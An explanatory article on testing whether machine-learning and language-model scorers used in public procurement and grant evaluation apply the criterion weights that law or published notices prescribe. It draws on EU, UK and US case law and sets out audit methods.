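# Testing whether a learned scoring model applies the criterion weights the law prescribes

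## Weighted scoring and the models that now do it

Weighted scoring is a way to choose among competing applications when some qualities matter more than others. Public bodies use it to award contracts, research grants and subsidies. Evaluators give each application points on criteria such as technical merit or price. A fixed formula multiplies the points on each criterion by a weight that reflects its importance and adds the results, and the application with the highest total wins. Some public bodies now give part of this work to machine-learning models, whose scoring comes from training rather than a written formula. With these models, it is no longer obvious that each criterion counts for as much as the law requires, so someone has to test whether it does.

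### The weighted sum

A criterion is a quality on which evaluators must judge the applications. The points an application gets on one criterion are its sub-score, which here always runs from 0 to 100. The mandated weight of a criterion is the share of the total score that a law or published notice assigns to it, and the weights together make 1. With sub-scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the total is

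S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a contract competition, the criteria usually fall under price and quality. GCA (2022), the UK's Government Commercial Agency, advises buyers that the weighting can differ between tenders but that the tender documents should state it clearly, which is also a legal duty in many systems. Evaluators should also know what each score means. In the agency's example, a 0 means no evidence of the expertise the contract needs, and a 1 means weak or incomplete evidence. Evaluators first score on their own, and a moderator then brings them to a common score. Human judgement goes only into the sub-scores, and anyone with a calculator can repeat the addition that follows.

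A weight works as a rate of exchange. Suppose the law prescribes

S = 0.50 quality + 0.30 price + 0.20 environment

Three extra points on quality then add 1.5 to the total, the same as five extra points on price. Suppose bid A has sub-scores of 80 for quality, 50 for price and 60 for environment, and bid B has 60, 80 and 60. (A high price sub-score means a low price.) A gets 40 + 15 + 12 = 67 and B gets 30 + 24 + 12 = 66. A wins by one point because its 20-point lead on quality adds 10 to its total, while B's 30-point lead on price adds 9.

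### A scorer that departs from the law

Now let the agency replace this arithmetic with a learned scorer, meaning any model whose scoring behaviour comes from training, including a language model that someone has prompted to score. Suppose that the scorer in fact computes

0.35 quality + 0.30 price + 0.10 environment + 0.25 length

where length is an index of how long the proposal is, from 0 to 100. The agency cannot see this formula. It sees only applications going in and totals coming out. Both bids have a length of 50.

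| | Quality | Price | Environment | Length | Total under the law | Total from the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 80 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 67 | 61.5 |
| Bid B | 60 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 66 | 63.5 |

The contract goes to B. Length added the same 12.5 points to both bids, so it affected the result only by taking 0.15 of the weight from quality and 0.10 from environment. A's lead on quality is now worth only 7 points, while B's lead on price is worth 9. A beats B only if quality weighs more than 1.5 times as much as price. That ratio is about 1.67 under the law and about 1.17 in the scorer. The scorer's weight on price is correct, so an auditor who checked only price would find no error. A could also win the contract back without improving its offer. If it padded its proposal until the length index rose from 50 to 60, it would score 64.

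Length is a proxy here, meaning a feature that is not a criterion but correlates with one and independently affects the score. Careful bidders may well write longer proposals, so that length and quality rise together. This is a problem only if a longer proposal of the same quality receives a higher total score.

Length can differ between applicants for reasons that have nothing to do with merit. In a call for pilot projects, CRANE (2026), a publicly funded UK network for cyber security research, allowed 1,500 words to applicants who wanted up to £10,000, 2,500 words for up to £20,000 and 4,000 words for up to £50,000. If a scorer rewarded length in such a competition, it would favour whoever asked for the most money. (Nothing here implies that CRANE's own tool did so.)

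### Where the weights ought to sit

How a scorer could come to compute the wrong formula depends on how its makers built it, and there are broadly three designs.

An agency can train a model on its archive to reproduce the scores or awards that old applications received. Nobody writes the mandated weights into such a model. It is supposed to learn them from the archive, on the reasoning that past panels applied the weights, so a model that reproduces the panels' results must have learned them too.

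That reasoning has a gap, because training adjusts the model until it matches past results, and quite different formulas can match them equally well. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the length of every proposal in the archive equalled 0.6 times its quality sub-score plus 0.4 times its environment sub-score. The scorer's 0.25 weight on length then adds 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 to the weight on quality and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 to the weight on environment. This raises them from 0.35 and 0.10 to 0.50 and 0.20, the weights the law prescribes. The faulty formula therefore reproduces every past total exactly, and the training data give no reason to prefer the lawful one. The two formulas give different totals only when a bid breaks the old pattern. Bid A would have a length of 72 under that pattern but has 50, and the missing 22 lower its total by 5.5 points. Bid B would have a length of 60 and loses only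 2.5 points.

Real archives are less tidy, which helps, but they have other problems. Past panels may not have followed the prescribed weights, and the weights may have changed between competitions. Many archives also record only who won. The la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona, a private funder, screens biomedical proposals with three algorithms trained on successful past applications, according to the press account *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. In one round, the foundation rejected 76 proposals at this stage and sent 638 to specialists, and 34 of those won funding. The algorithms look for proposals that are unlikely to be selected, so anything that influenced earlier selections can affect the screening, even if it was not a criterion.

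Another design does not use the archive. The agency gives a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the application and a prompt. The prompt is a set of written instructions that lists the criteria and their weights and asks for one total. It is meant to make the model apply the weights, but the figure 0.50 in a prompt is text like the rest, and no step in the program has to multiply anything by it. The model can return a total of 63.5 without producing a sub-score for quality. If it does write out sub-scores first, the total may still differ from their weighted sum.

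In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design, with criteria but no weights. They had six freely downloadable models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, using prompts taken from the councils' assessment criteria. There were six main criteria, but the researchers had received only the vision and approach sections of each application. They kept the other criteria in the instructions, partly because the approach section might contain something relevant to them. The models still returned overall scores. Someone who sees only an average of 4.8 out of 6 cannot tell how much, if at all, the team's capability contributed to it.

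The total scores also depended on the wording of the prompt, which no law or notice settles. On one set of 282 applications, the same model averaged 4.82 with long instructions and 4.41 with short ones. This difference doesn't prove that the weights changed, since a uniform drop in all scores would produce the same result.

The best model's scores, averaged over ten runs, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Their correlation with funding panel members' scores was 0.17. Both correlations are modest, but individual reviewers correlated with one another at only about 0.24, and the models had to be small enough to run in a sealed computing environment, so larger ones may do better. Agreement with reviewers doesn't show that a model weights the criteria correctly, because it could agree closely by relying on a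 proxy, as in the archive above. A model could also apply the weights exactly as told and still disagree with reviewers because it judged quality differently.

Both designs described so far produce an overall-score model, which reads an application and returns a single total without fixed arithmetic on sub-scores. In the remaining design, the model gives a sub-score for each criterion, and ordinary code multiplies these by the mandated weights and adds the products. The weights are written in the code, where anyone can read them, and the multiplication is exact.

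This is a real gain, but a smaller one than it appears, because the code cannot check what the sub-scores measure. Suppose the number labelled "quality" is really 0.7 quality + 0.3 length, and the number labelled "environment" is half environment and half length. When the code applies the weights of 0.50 and 0.20, the effective weights are 0.35 for quality, 0.10 for environment and 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 for length, which is the faulty formula again. Bid A gets 71 for "quality" and 55 for "environment", bid B gets 57 and 55, and B wins by 63.5 to 61.5 even though the code applies the prescribed weights correctly.

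A project in the US state of Georgia is close to this design. *AI-Powered Vendor Evaluation Lightens the Load in Government Procurement* describes a tool that the Georgia Technology Authority, the state's technology agency, built between January and May 2025. The tool matches passages in a vendor's bid to each mandatory question and rates every answer on a six-step scale from "No Response" to "Excellent". It adds a justification, supporting quotations and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and human evaluators can change the scores. The agency used it on a multi-million-dollar technology contract and reports that evaluation took nearly 50% less time. It also removes vendors' names where appropriate, which eliminates one possible proxy but leaves others, such as length.

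The project description does not explain how the ratings turn into points or what weights apply. It reports over 90% "consistency in scoring". If that means repeated runs agree, the consistency is useful but is not evidence about the weights, because the faulty formula also gives the same bid the same total every time.

KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* announces a publicly funded project at the UK's Open University. The project will test AI "agents" in several roles, including specialists that each score a criterion such as originality or methodological rigour.

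### Current public use

China has gone furthest in planning for national use. In Hefei, the public trading centre and the technology company iFLYTEK developed a language model for public tenders. According to *Across China* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, they trained it on 290 laws and regulations and on 82.9 terabytes of data that included past tenders and bids. In a tender for lifts, the model produced an evaluation report in 15 minutes, work that typically takes five experts three and a half hours, and the human panel unanimously approved its conclusions. Experts later reviewed 657 project cases and unanimously adopted the model's conclusions in 91.17% of them. But experts who start from a finished report may well be easier to persuade than experts who score the bids afresh, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the model weighs criteria as it should. Eight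 government departments have nonetheless directed that AI cover key tendering tasks, including assisted evaluation, across the whole country by the end of 2027.

The United States has no federal acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids (Federal News Network, *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI*, 2026). Even so, the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in important evaluations, and a company has already sued over a $450 million Army contract (Robles, *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, 2026).

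The best-known case in Britain is that of CRANE, a network whose call document allowed AI tools in the "initial assessment of proposals" and left the final ranking to a human panel. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September 2026 that AI had eliminated half the applications before any person read them. After academics protested, the network agreed to review all of them again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines one. CRANE's tool determined the decision for the eliminated half, whatever role the panel kept in ranking the rest.

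CRANE's call listed seven criteria, from fit to the call to responsible research, but gave them no weights and told applicants that the panel would rank by "overall quality". An auditor could still test whether the tool rewarded length, but the call set no weights to test it against, so the auditor could not check whether it weighted the criteria correctly.

That may change for other British grants. UKRI, the public body that funds CRANE, announced in September 2026 that it would try a weighted multi-criteria assessment. It also plans a retrospective trial that compares what AI would have concluded about past applications with what people decided. The trial will measure how often the two agree, so on its own it would not expose a scorer like the one in the example, which agrees with the lawful formula every time on the right archive.

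## What the law requires and how to state it as a testable claim

An auditor can test a scorer's weights only against weights that someone has fixed. EU law comes closest to providing these, because buyers must normally publish a numerical weight for each criterion before firms prepare their bids. In Britain a buyer may publish a ranking instead, and US federal agencies often describe the importance of their criteria in words. Even a numerical weight is ambiguous, because "a weight of 50%" can mean at least three things, and a scorer can satisfy one of them but not another.

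### Weights that buyers must publish

Under the EU's 2004 directive on public contracts, a buyer who judged bids on more than price had to publish the relative weight of each criterion, as either a single number or a range. A buyer who could show that weighting was impossible could instead list the criteria in descending order of importance. The 2014 directive now in force keeps these rules. Its Article 67, *Contract award criteria*, lets buyers look for the best ratio of price to quality.

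Publishing the weights lets bidders plan. A firm that knows quality counts for 50% and price for 30% can work out whether a better but more expensive design is worth offering. It can't if the buyer sets the weights later, as a Greek municipality did in *Lianakis* (2008). The municipality's notice listed three criteria in order of priority, and its evaluation committee gave them weights of 60%, 20% and 20% only after the bids had come in. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a buyer may not apply weighting rules or sub-criteria that it has not told bidders about.

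The Court allows a buyer to weight sub-criteria (the parts into which it divides a criterion) after the deadline, under three conditions. The weights must not alter the published criteria, must not be such that they would have affected how firms prepared their bids, and must not discriminate against any firm.

### The Flemish housing survey

A buyer can also publish its weights on time and then score the bids in a way that departs from them, which is the more likely failure with a learned scorer. The main authority on this is the Court of Justice's *TNS Dimarso* (2016).

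In January 2012 the Flemish Region in Belgium invited bids for a large survey of housing, worth an estimated €1.4 million. The call gave two criteria, quality and price, and marked each "50/100". Four firms bid. The evaluation committee rated the quality of each bid as high, satisfactory or low. It then looked at the prices, without putting them on any scale, and drew up a ranking. (The two price-score columns below are an added calculation and played no part in the case.)

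| Rank | Bidder | Quality rating | Price for 7,000 interviews | Price score, proportional | Price score, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ipsos Belgium | High | €913,570 | 92.2 | 51.0 |
| 2 | Significant GfK | High | €975,520 | 86.4 | 8.2 |
| 3 | TNS Dimarso | High | €987,360 | 85.3 | 0 |
| 4 | New Information & Data | Low | €842,608 | 100 | 100 |

Three bids had the same rating, so price alone decided their order, and Ipsos won. New Information & Data bid about €71,000 less than Ipsos but came last because the committee had rated its quality low.

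TNS Dimarso asked the Belgian Council of State to annul the award, arguing that the region had not properly applied its own 50/50 weights. The Council of State then asked the Court of Justice whether a buyer must publish its evaluation method as well as its weights. The Court of Justice answered that the buyer need not, since a committee must have some leeway in how it works. But the method may not alter the criteria or their relative weights, and bidders must be able to "establish objectively the actual importance given to an award criterion relative to another". The Court considered that the Flemish procedure could not reflect differences in quality relative to price, and that it "was capable of affecting the price criterion by giving it decisive weight". It left the Council of State to decide whether the region had departed from its weights.

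That finding is hard to make because the region never converted its prices into points. The Belgian court had noted that buyers do this in several ways and that the choice can decide the outcome. On a proportional scale, the cheapest bid gets 100 points and every other bid gets 100 times the lowest price divided by its own price. On a straight-line scale, the cheapest bid gets 100, the most expensive gets 0, and the bids in between lose points evenly as price rises.

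On the proportional scale, Ipsos leads TNS Dimarso by 6.9 points on price. With equal weights, TNS Dimarso would have overtaken Ipsos if its quality had been more than 6.9 points better, and two bids that both deserve a "high" could easily differ by that much. On the straight-line scale the lead is 51 points, and a quality difference that large within one rating is implausible. Both scales fit a published weight of 50 for price. Whether the coarse ratings kept TNS Dimarso from ranking above Ipsos therefore depends on how prices are converted to points, which nobody had specified.

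Finer scales reduce this problem but don't remove it. If an agency spread the six steps of Georgia's rating scale evenly from 0 to 100, the steps would be 20 points apart, and two bids that differed by 6.9 points could still get the same rating.

The judgment concerned a human committee, but its reasoning does not depend on who or what does the scoring. If courts treat a learned scorer as a method of evaluation, an agency will not have to publish the model, but it will normally have to settle on its method, presumably including the model version and the wording of the prompt, before it opens the bids. It will also have to make sure that the method does not change the weights. The judgment's test is the method's effect, so an auditor need not show that anyone meant to change the weights or explain how the model changed them.

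The scorer in the running example would fail because it gives quality and environment too little weight and because it rewards length, which the notice never mentioned. Rewarding length would break the rule against unannounced criteria even if the other three weights were exactly right.

### A legal minimum for quality

In September 2026, the European Commission proposed limiting buyers' freedom to choose their weights. Its Public Procurement Act would replace the three 2014 directives with a single regulation. According to the Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*, quality would have to count for at least 30%, or 50% in labour-intensive contracts, unless the buyer explained how it would secure quality by other means. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* adds that a buyer could award a contract on price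 alone if its specifications or contract conditions guaranteed quality.

"Quality" here includes environmental and social considerations. In the running example, the notice gives quality a total weight of 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, well above either minimum. The faulty scorer gives the same two criteria 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, so in a labour-intensive contract the scoring would not comply with the law, even though the notice would.

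In an ordinary contract the same scorer would meet the 30% minimum, so testing only the minimum would miss its errors. In the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, trade unions and businesses makes the related complaint that Article 98 of the proposal has environmental and social considerations compete with staff qualifications, innovation and other criteria for one fixed share of the score. Only the separate weights in the notice prevent a scorer from ignoring environment altogether and meeting the minimum through its weight on technical quality.

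The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on it, and it would apply only two years after entering into force, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. In late September, Euro2day's *Δημόσια έργα* (2026), a Greek press report, said the proposal was going to public consultation, with changes due by 2030. The minimum for quality may still be changed or dropped. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft that leaked in July, notes that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board criticised this provision in April and gave a positive opinion in June only "with reservations".

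The European Commission describes automated checks of whether firms are eligible to bid and a data-mining tool that scores the risk of fraud, but its questions and answers do not mention software that scores the bids themselves. Unless the final regulation contains a specific rule, learned scorers will presumably fall under the general duty to respect the published weights.

### Rankings and descriptions

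Under section 23 of the UK's *Procurement Act 2023*, a buyer using several criteria must indicate their relative importance by "weighting each as representing a percentage of total importance", by ranking them or by describing it in another way. The buyer must also describe how it will assess bids against the criteria, so the Act requires more disclosure of the method than *TNS Dimarso* does.

A ranking gives an auditor much less to test. If the notice in the running example had only ranked quality above price and price above environment, the scorer's weights of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10 would follow that order. Its only remaining fault would be the 0.25 weight on length, which is higher than the weight on environment.

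In the US, section 3306 of title 41 of the US Code also requires civilian agencies to establish the relative importance of their evaluation factors. They must disclose whether all the other factors combined are significantly more important than cost or price, approximately equal to it, or significantly less important. Agencies may add numerical weights. In 2025 the government began a broad rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which implements such statutes, so an auditor should work from the version that governed the solicitation.

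An agency that does score proposals numerically cannot choose the winner from the scores alone. PubKGroup's *How Did the Agency Flub this Best-Value Tradeoff?*, a trade summary, describes an Air Force contract for training and administrative services. R&K Enterprise Solutions offered a lower price than its rival CETA, but CETA had a higher weighted technical score, and the Air Force decided that CETA's technical superiority justified the extra cost. R&K protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears such challenges. The GAO rejected R&K's complaints about the technical evaluation of its proposal. But it sustained the protest because the Air Force had compared only the numerical scores and had not mentioned R&K's proposal in the award decision. The GAO recommended that the Air Force weigh the proposals again.

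A scorer that applied every weight exactly would not have saved that award. Testing the weights can still show whether a model's scores fit the importance the agency announced, but an official has to compare the proposals themselves and judge whether the better one is worth its price.

The statutory wording is also hard to turn into a number. Congress barred the implementing regulations from defining "significantly more important" as a numerical weight that applies uniformly to all solicitations. In the running example, quality and environment together outweigh price by 0.70 to 0.30 under the notice, a ratio of 2.3, but by 0.45 to 0.30 in the scorer, a ratio of 1.5. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a ratio of 1.5 counts as "significantly more important", so the auditor has to choose a threshold before testing and be ready to defend it.

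Some grant schemes are much more exact. The European Commission's formal work programme for 2023 to 2025 set the weights for its Marie Skłodowska-Curie Postdoctoral Fellowships, which fund researchers who move between countries, at 50% for excellence, 30% for impact and 20% for implementation. Evaluators score each criterion from 0 to 5, so a proposal with 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5 gets 45 + 24 + 14 = 83 out of 100. A proposal that scores below 70 cannot win funding, however weak the competition, so the total score matters as well as the ranking.

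### Three readings of "weight"

In the most literal reading, a weight is a coefficient, the number by which a formula multiplies a sub-score. An overall-score model may contain no such number, but its behaviour has a counterpart, the measured weight. This is how many points the total changes when quality changes by one point and everything else stays the same.

A weight can also mean a rate of exchange between criteria, such as the 1.67 points of price that a point of quality is worth under the lawful formula. Coefficients and exchange rates are usually wrong together, but a scorer can have the wrong coefficients and the right exchange rates. For example, a scorer that halves the lawful total and adds 50 has measured weights of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, half of what they should be. A point of quality is still worth 1.67 points of price, and every competition has the same winner as under the lawful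 formula. Bids A and B get 83.5 and 83 instead of 67 and 66. This does no harm in a contract competition, but in a scheme with a pass mark of 70, an application with a lawful total of 45 would get 72.5 and become eligible for funding.

On the remaining reading, a criterion's weight is its share of influence, meaning how much of the variation in total scores it accounts for across a set of applications. This depends on the applications as well as the formula. Bids A and B have the same sub-score for environment, so environment had no influence on which of them won, despite its mandated weight of 0.20. Suppose instead that quality sub-scores in a competition run only from 70 to 80, while price sub-scores run from 20 to 100. Under the lawful formula, quality can separate two bids by at most 5 points and price by up to 24. Price has most of the influence, even though its coefficient is smaller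 and the formula has been applied correctly.

### Which reading the law supports

The clearest support for the coefficient reading is *Proximus v Council* (2019), a judgment of the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. The case concerned a contract for cybersecurity services for the Council of the European Union. The published formula was G = 0.60Q + 0.40F, where Q was the technical score and F the price score. F combined scores for four packages of services, each with its own published weight. The losing bidder, Proximus, argued that the "genuine weighting" of the packages was different and that the Council should have derived it from the prices on offer and the expected volumes. The General Court rejected this argument because Proximus's calculation left out the formula in the tender documents. The published weights already reflected the importance that the buyer attached to each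 package.

The price formula in that case shows that a coefficient can reveal little about influence. For each package, the Council divided a bidder's price by the sum of all the bidders' prices, multiplied the result by 2, subtracted it from 1 and multiplied by 100. If three bidders ask €100 for a package and a fourth asks €110, the first three each get about 51.2 points and the fourth gets about 46.3. At a weight of 0.40, this 10% difference in price changes the total by about 2 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

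Bidders could not have known this rate in advance either, since it depends on their rivals' prices. The General Court accepted this because the tender documents had set out the formula from the start. So EU law protects the rate between one sub-score and another, once a lawful method has produced the sub-scores, but it does not guarantee that bidders will know the rate between quality and euros in advance.

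*TNS Dimarso* is harder to classify. The Court's complaint was about the exchange rate, although its objection that price could gain "decisive weight" sounds like a concern about influence. Extra quality within the "high" rating earned no extra points, so the procedure could not register a difference in quality among the three leading bids if there was one. If the bids really had been equally good, price would have decided among them under any 50/50 formula, and the Court would have had nothing to object to. The judgment does not settle how fine a scale must be, so an auditor who meets a scorer that bunches its totals will have to argue whether its scale is fine enough.

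The best argument against reading legal weights as shares of influence is that bidders are entitled to know the weights while they prepare their bids, and nobody can calculate shares of influence until the bids arrive. The same argument applies to the British phrase "a percentage of total importance", which could otherwise suggest a share of influence. It also applies to the Commission's proposed 30%, which the questions and answers call a "minimum weighting" and Loyens & Loeff describe as a share of "the total score". A buyer could avoid this problem by publishing a rule that rescales the sub-scores after the bids arrive so that each criterion has the intended influence, but none of these texts requires such a rule.

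The fellowship scheme's pass mark supports the coefficient reading. Where only the order of the applications counts, testing the exchange rate makes more sense, and a scorer that only halves the scale and adds 50 should pass. US solicitations that state relative importance in words support at most a rough exchange rate. Shares of influence are still worth measuring in every case, because an unexpected share can point to a scale that hides differences, as in Flanders.

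### Writing the claim down

The claim that a model follows the law is too vague to test unless it specifies the criteria, their scales, the applications covered, the meaning of "weight" and the tolerance. The tolerance is the largest gap between measured and mandated weight that the audit will accept.

The claim should quote the criteria from the notice. It should also list the features that ought to have no weight, such as length, because a scorer can apply every published weight correctly and still give weight to something else. If the notice gives a range for a weight, any measured weight within that range complies. If it gives only a ranking, the claim becomes a set of inequalities between weights.

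The claim has to define its scales carefully, including how prices convert to points and who decides that a bid deserves 80 for quality. If the sub-scores come from the model under test, the auditor can check little beyond the model's arithmetic. Independent evaluators are a better source, though they often disagree, as the UK grant reviewers did in the study by Thelwall and colleagues. Averaging several evaluators' scores helps. It also helps to test changes to a bid when evaluators can agree more easily on the size of the change than on the bid's absolute quality.

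The result can depend on which applications the claim covers. The faulty scorer would pass if the claim covered only applications whose length corresponds to their quality and environment, so the claim should also cover plausible exceptions, such as a short, high-quality proposal. It can leave out applications that the notice excludes, such as those that fail a mandatory requirement.

The law does not set a tolerance. A buyer may not alter the weights at all, but every measurement has some error, so the auditor needs a margin and a reason for it. One way to justify a margin is to check whether errors within it could change who wins. Suppose bid A beats bid B by only one point under the lawful formula. With a tolerance of 0.05, a scorer that weights quality at 0.45 and price at 0.35 would pass. A's lead on quality would then add 9 points and B's lead on price 10.5, so B would win the contract.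 With a tolerance of 0.02, the worst case is 0.48 and 0.32, where both leads are worth 9.6 points and the bids tie. Closer competitions would need a smaller margin, and no tolerance above zero guarantees the lawful winner in every competition.

For the running example, with 0.02 as the tolerance, the claim reads:

> For complete bids under this notice, including short, high-quality bids and long, low-quality bids, raising one sub-score by one point with everything else unchanged raises the total by 0.50 points for quality, 0.30 for price and 0.20 for environment, each to within 0.02. Raising the length index alone by one point changes the total by no more than 0.02. Independent evaluators set the quality and environment sub-scores, and the formula in the notice sets the price sub-score.

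This uses the coefficient reading. To test exchange rates instead, the auditor would replace the three figures with two ratios, 1.67 for quality to price and 1.5 for price to environment, and set a tolerance for each. The faulty scorer fails both versions, and its ratio of price to environment is 3 instead of 1.5.

What an auditor can test also depends on the access they have. With query access, they can submit applications, including altered ones, and see the total scores. With logs, they can see past applications and the scores those received. With access to internals, they can examine the model's parameters and the calculations it performs while scoring, but an agency that rents its model from a vendor may be unable to give this access.

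| Test | What it can answer | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate totals from recorded sub-scores | Coefficients, but not what the sub-scores measure | Logs that include sub-scores |
| Estimate weights from past scores | Coefficients and exchange rates, if criteria and proxies varied separately | Logs and independent sub-scores |
| Change one feature of an application at a time | Coefficients, exchange rates and the weight of a proxy such as length | Queries |
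| Trade one criterion against another until two bids tie | Exchange rates | Queries and independent sub-scores |
| Compare rankings across whole competitions | Shares of influence, and how often the winner differs from the lawful one | Logs or queries, and independent sub-scores |
| Ask the model to explain its scores | No reading by itself, but it can suggest features to test | Queries |
| Examine the model's calculations | No reading by itself, but it can help to show how a proxy affects the score | Internals |

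## How auditors and courts check a fixed scoring formula

When scores come from a written formula, an auditor can check most of the scoring with the notice, the competition file and a calculator. The auditor starts with the published rule, then checks the evidence behind each sub-score, followed by the totals, the software and the evaluators' reasons. Judges do much of the same work when a losing bidder sues. Several of these checks also work for a learned scorer, but recalculation, the most precise one, needs a formula.

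### The published rule

An auditor starts with the notice that bidders saw, including every amendment, and compares it with the instructions that evaluators used. The comparison catches wrong weights in a spreadsheet, unannounced criteria, and definitions that changed during the process. Starting from the notice also keeps auditors from testing a rule they made up themselves.

Part of the dispute in GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026) was about what "scale" meant in a solicitation. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had chosen Omni Fed to run cloud services for the government's background-check system. The agency had told bidders in the solicitation to expect credit for past contracts "similar in scope and scale" to the new work. Salient, a losing bidder, argued that scale must include dollar value. The new order was worth more than $400 million, and by Salient's count none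 of Omni's earlier federal cloud awards had exceeded $10 million.

The GAO rejected this argument because the solicitation had not asked bidders what their past contracts were worth. It then looked at the size of the work itself. The agency expected an average of 200 to 500 software developers to use the new system, and a form completed by an Air Force official confirmed that one of Omni's existing contracts served 600.

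### From evidence to sub-score

To trace a file, the auditor picks a sub-score, reads the finding behind it and looks for the passage in the application that supports the finding. This catches credit or blame that has no basis. The auditor can also start from a strong passage in the application and check whether the score sheet reflects it, which catches merit that the evaluators overlooked.

In *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the GAO traced several findings in this way. The Army had awarded a $449.4 million support contract at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to Southwest Range Services, which already did the work. Trax had bid $420.0 million. The Army's evaluators credited Southwest Range with promising to keep 100% of the current staff, and Trax objected that the proposal promised only 97%. The GAO checked the proposal and found that the 97% was the share of staff the firm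 had kept when its existing contract began in December 2019. A chart in the same section showed the matching 3% loss. Another passage promised to retain the entire workforce, so the credit had a basis.

The Army conceded that one finding against Trax was wrong. The evaluators had recorded a weakness because they believed Trax planned to reassign staff by mirroring the range's own organisation. Trax replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. Anyone who checked the passage before the award could have caught the error.

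Nobody can trace every finding in a large archive, so auditors usually take a sample. If 5% of files contain an unsupported finding, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of them (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). With 59 files, the chance falls just below 5%, so an auditor who finds nothing wrong in them can be fairly confident that fewer than one file in 20 has such an error. The sample could still miss a rare error that decides a large contract, so it makes sense to trace every file in the closest competitions as well.

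### Recalculating the totals

Recalculation means computing each total again from the recorded sub-scores and the mandated weights, then comparing it with the total awarded. Suppose someone swapped the price and environment weights when setting up the spreadsheet for the running example. Bid A's recorded total would be 40 + 10 + 18 = 68 instead of 67, and bid B's would be 30 + 16 + 18 = 64 instead of 66. A still wins, so nobody has much reason to complain, but recalculation reveals the error in both totals.

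Even careful documents contain small errors. In the Trax decision, the GAO says the two prices differ by $29,379,878, but the prices it lists differ by $29,379,838, a $40 discrepancy that had no effect.

Recalculation can also show whether an error changed the outcome. If evaluators gave bid B one point too few for quality, its correct total is 66.5 and A still wins. If they gave it three too few, its correct total is 67.5 and B should have won. Similarly, the GAO upholds a US bid protest only if the bidder would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. When an agency rates bids in words, nobody can calculate the effect of an error so exactly. The GAO judged the mistakenly assigned weakness harmless because the official who chose Southwest Range had not relied on it. The weakness also belonged to a subfactor that the solicitation made significantly less important than the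 other subfactor under the same heading.

The GAO rejected Salient's protest using a best-case version of the same test. The agency had given Salient the lowest rating on two factors. The GAO did not decide whether those ratings were right, because even with the highest rating on both, Salient would only have matched Omni's ratings, and its price would still have been $78 million higher. The agency had already declined to pay more for another bidder with ratings equal to Omni's.

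The clearest example of a court correcting numerical scores is the British High Court case *Energysolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority*, decided by Fraser (2016). The Authority ran a competition from 2012 to 2014 for a contract to decommission 12 nuclear sites, with a funding limit of about £4.2 billion for the first seven years. A consortium called CFP won with 86.48%, and a rival called RSS got 85.42%. Energy Solutions, a member of RSS, sued for about £100 million in damages.

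The authority's evaluators had used a computer system called AWARD to note and evaluate the bids. Energy Solutions examined their entries during the litigation and then brought a further claim. Fraser went through the disputed requirements one by one, which took up 573 of the judgment's 948 paragraphs, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan's *Lessons to be learned from the case of EnergySolutions*. Because evaluators have some room for judgement, he changed a score only where he found a "manifest error" and did not mark the bids afresh. An appendix lists the adjusted scores.

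The case later reached the UK Supreme Court over the rules on damages, as *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority v EnergySolutions EU Ltd* (2017). An extract from that judgment in vLex's *EnergySolutions EU Ltd v Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* gives the corrected totals. RSS rose by 6.06 points to 91.48% and CFP fell by 0.92 points to 85.56%, which turned RSS's loss by about one point into a win by about six.

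The authority made the errors when it assessed the bids, so an auditor who only re-added its recorded scores would presumably have got 86.48% and 85.42% and found nothing wrong. Tracing provided the corrected sub-scores, and recalculation then showed that they changed the winner.

Fraser also found that CFP had failed two threshold requirements and that the authority should have disqualified it. Checking the weighted sum could not reveal this, because a disqualified bid should not have a total. The law firm CMS's *Mitigating the risk of procurement challenge* mentions that the descriptions of what would justify a 5 ("Excellent") and a 3 ("Fair") changed. A new description can change sub-scores without changing any weight, so an auditor has to know which description the evaluators used.

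### Test cases and code

If software does the arithmetic, the auditor can test it with invented bids whose correct totals are known. A small set for the running example might look like this.

| Invented bid | Quality | Price | Environment | Correct result | Example of an error it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | Wrong weight on quality |
| Price only | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 | Price and environment swapped (gives 20) |
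| Environment only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 | Price and environment swapped (gives 30) |
| Missing price score | 80 | none | 60 | No total until someone supplies the score | Software counts the gap as zero (gives 52) |
| Failed mandatory requirement | 100 | 100 | 100 | Excluded | Software ranks the bid first |

A bid with 60 for both price and environment would get the right total even if the software swapped the two weights, so the auditor should use bids whose scores differ between criteria. The auditor should also include pairs of bids with very close totals, because software that rounds too early can create a tie, for example by rounding both 66.6 and 67.4 to 67.

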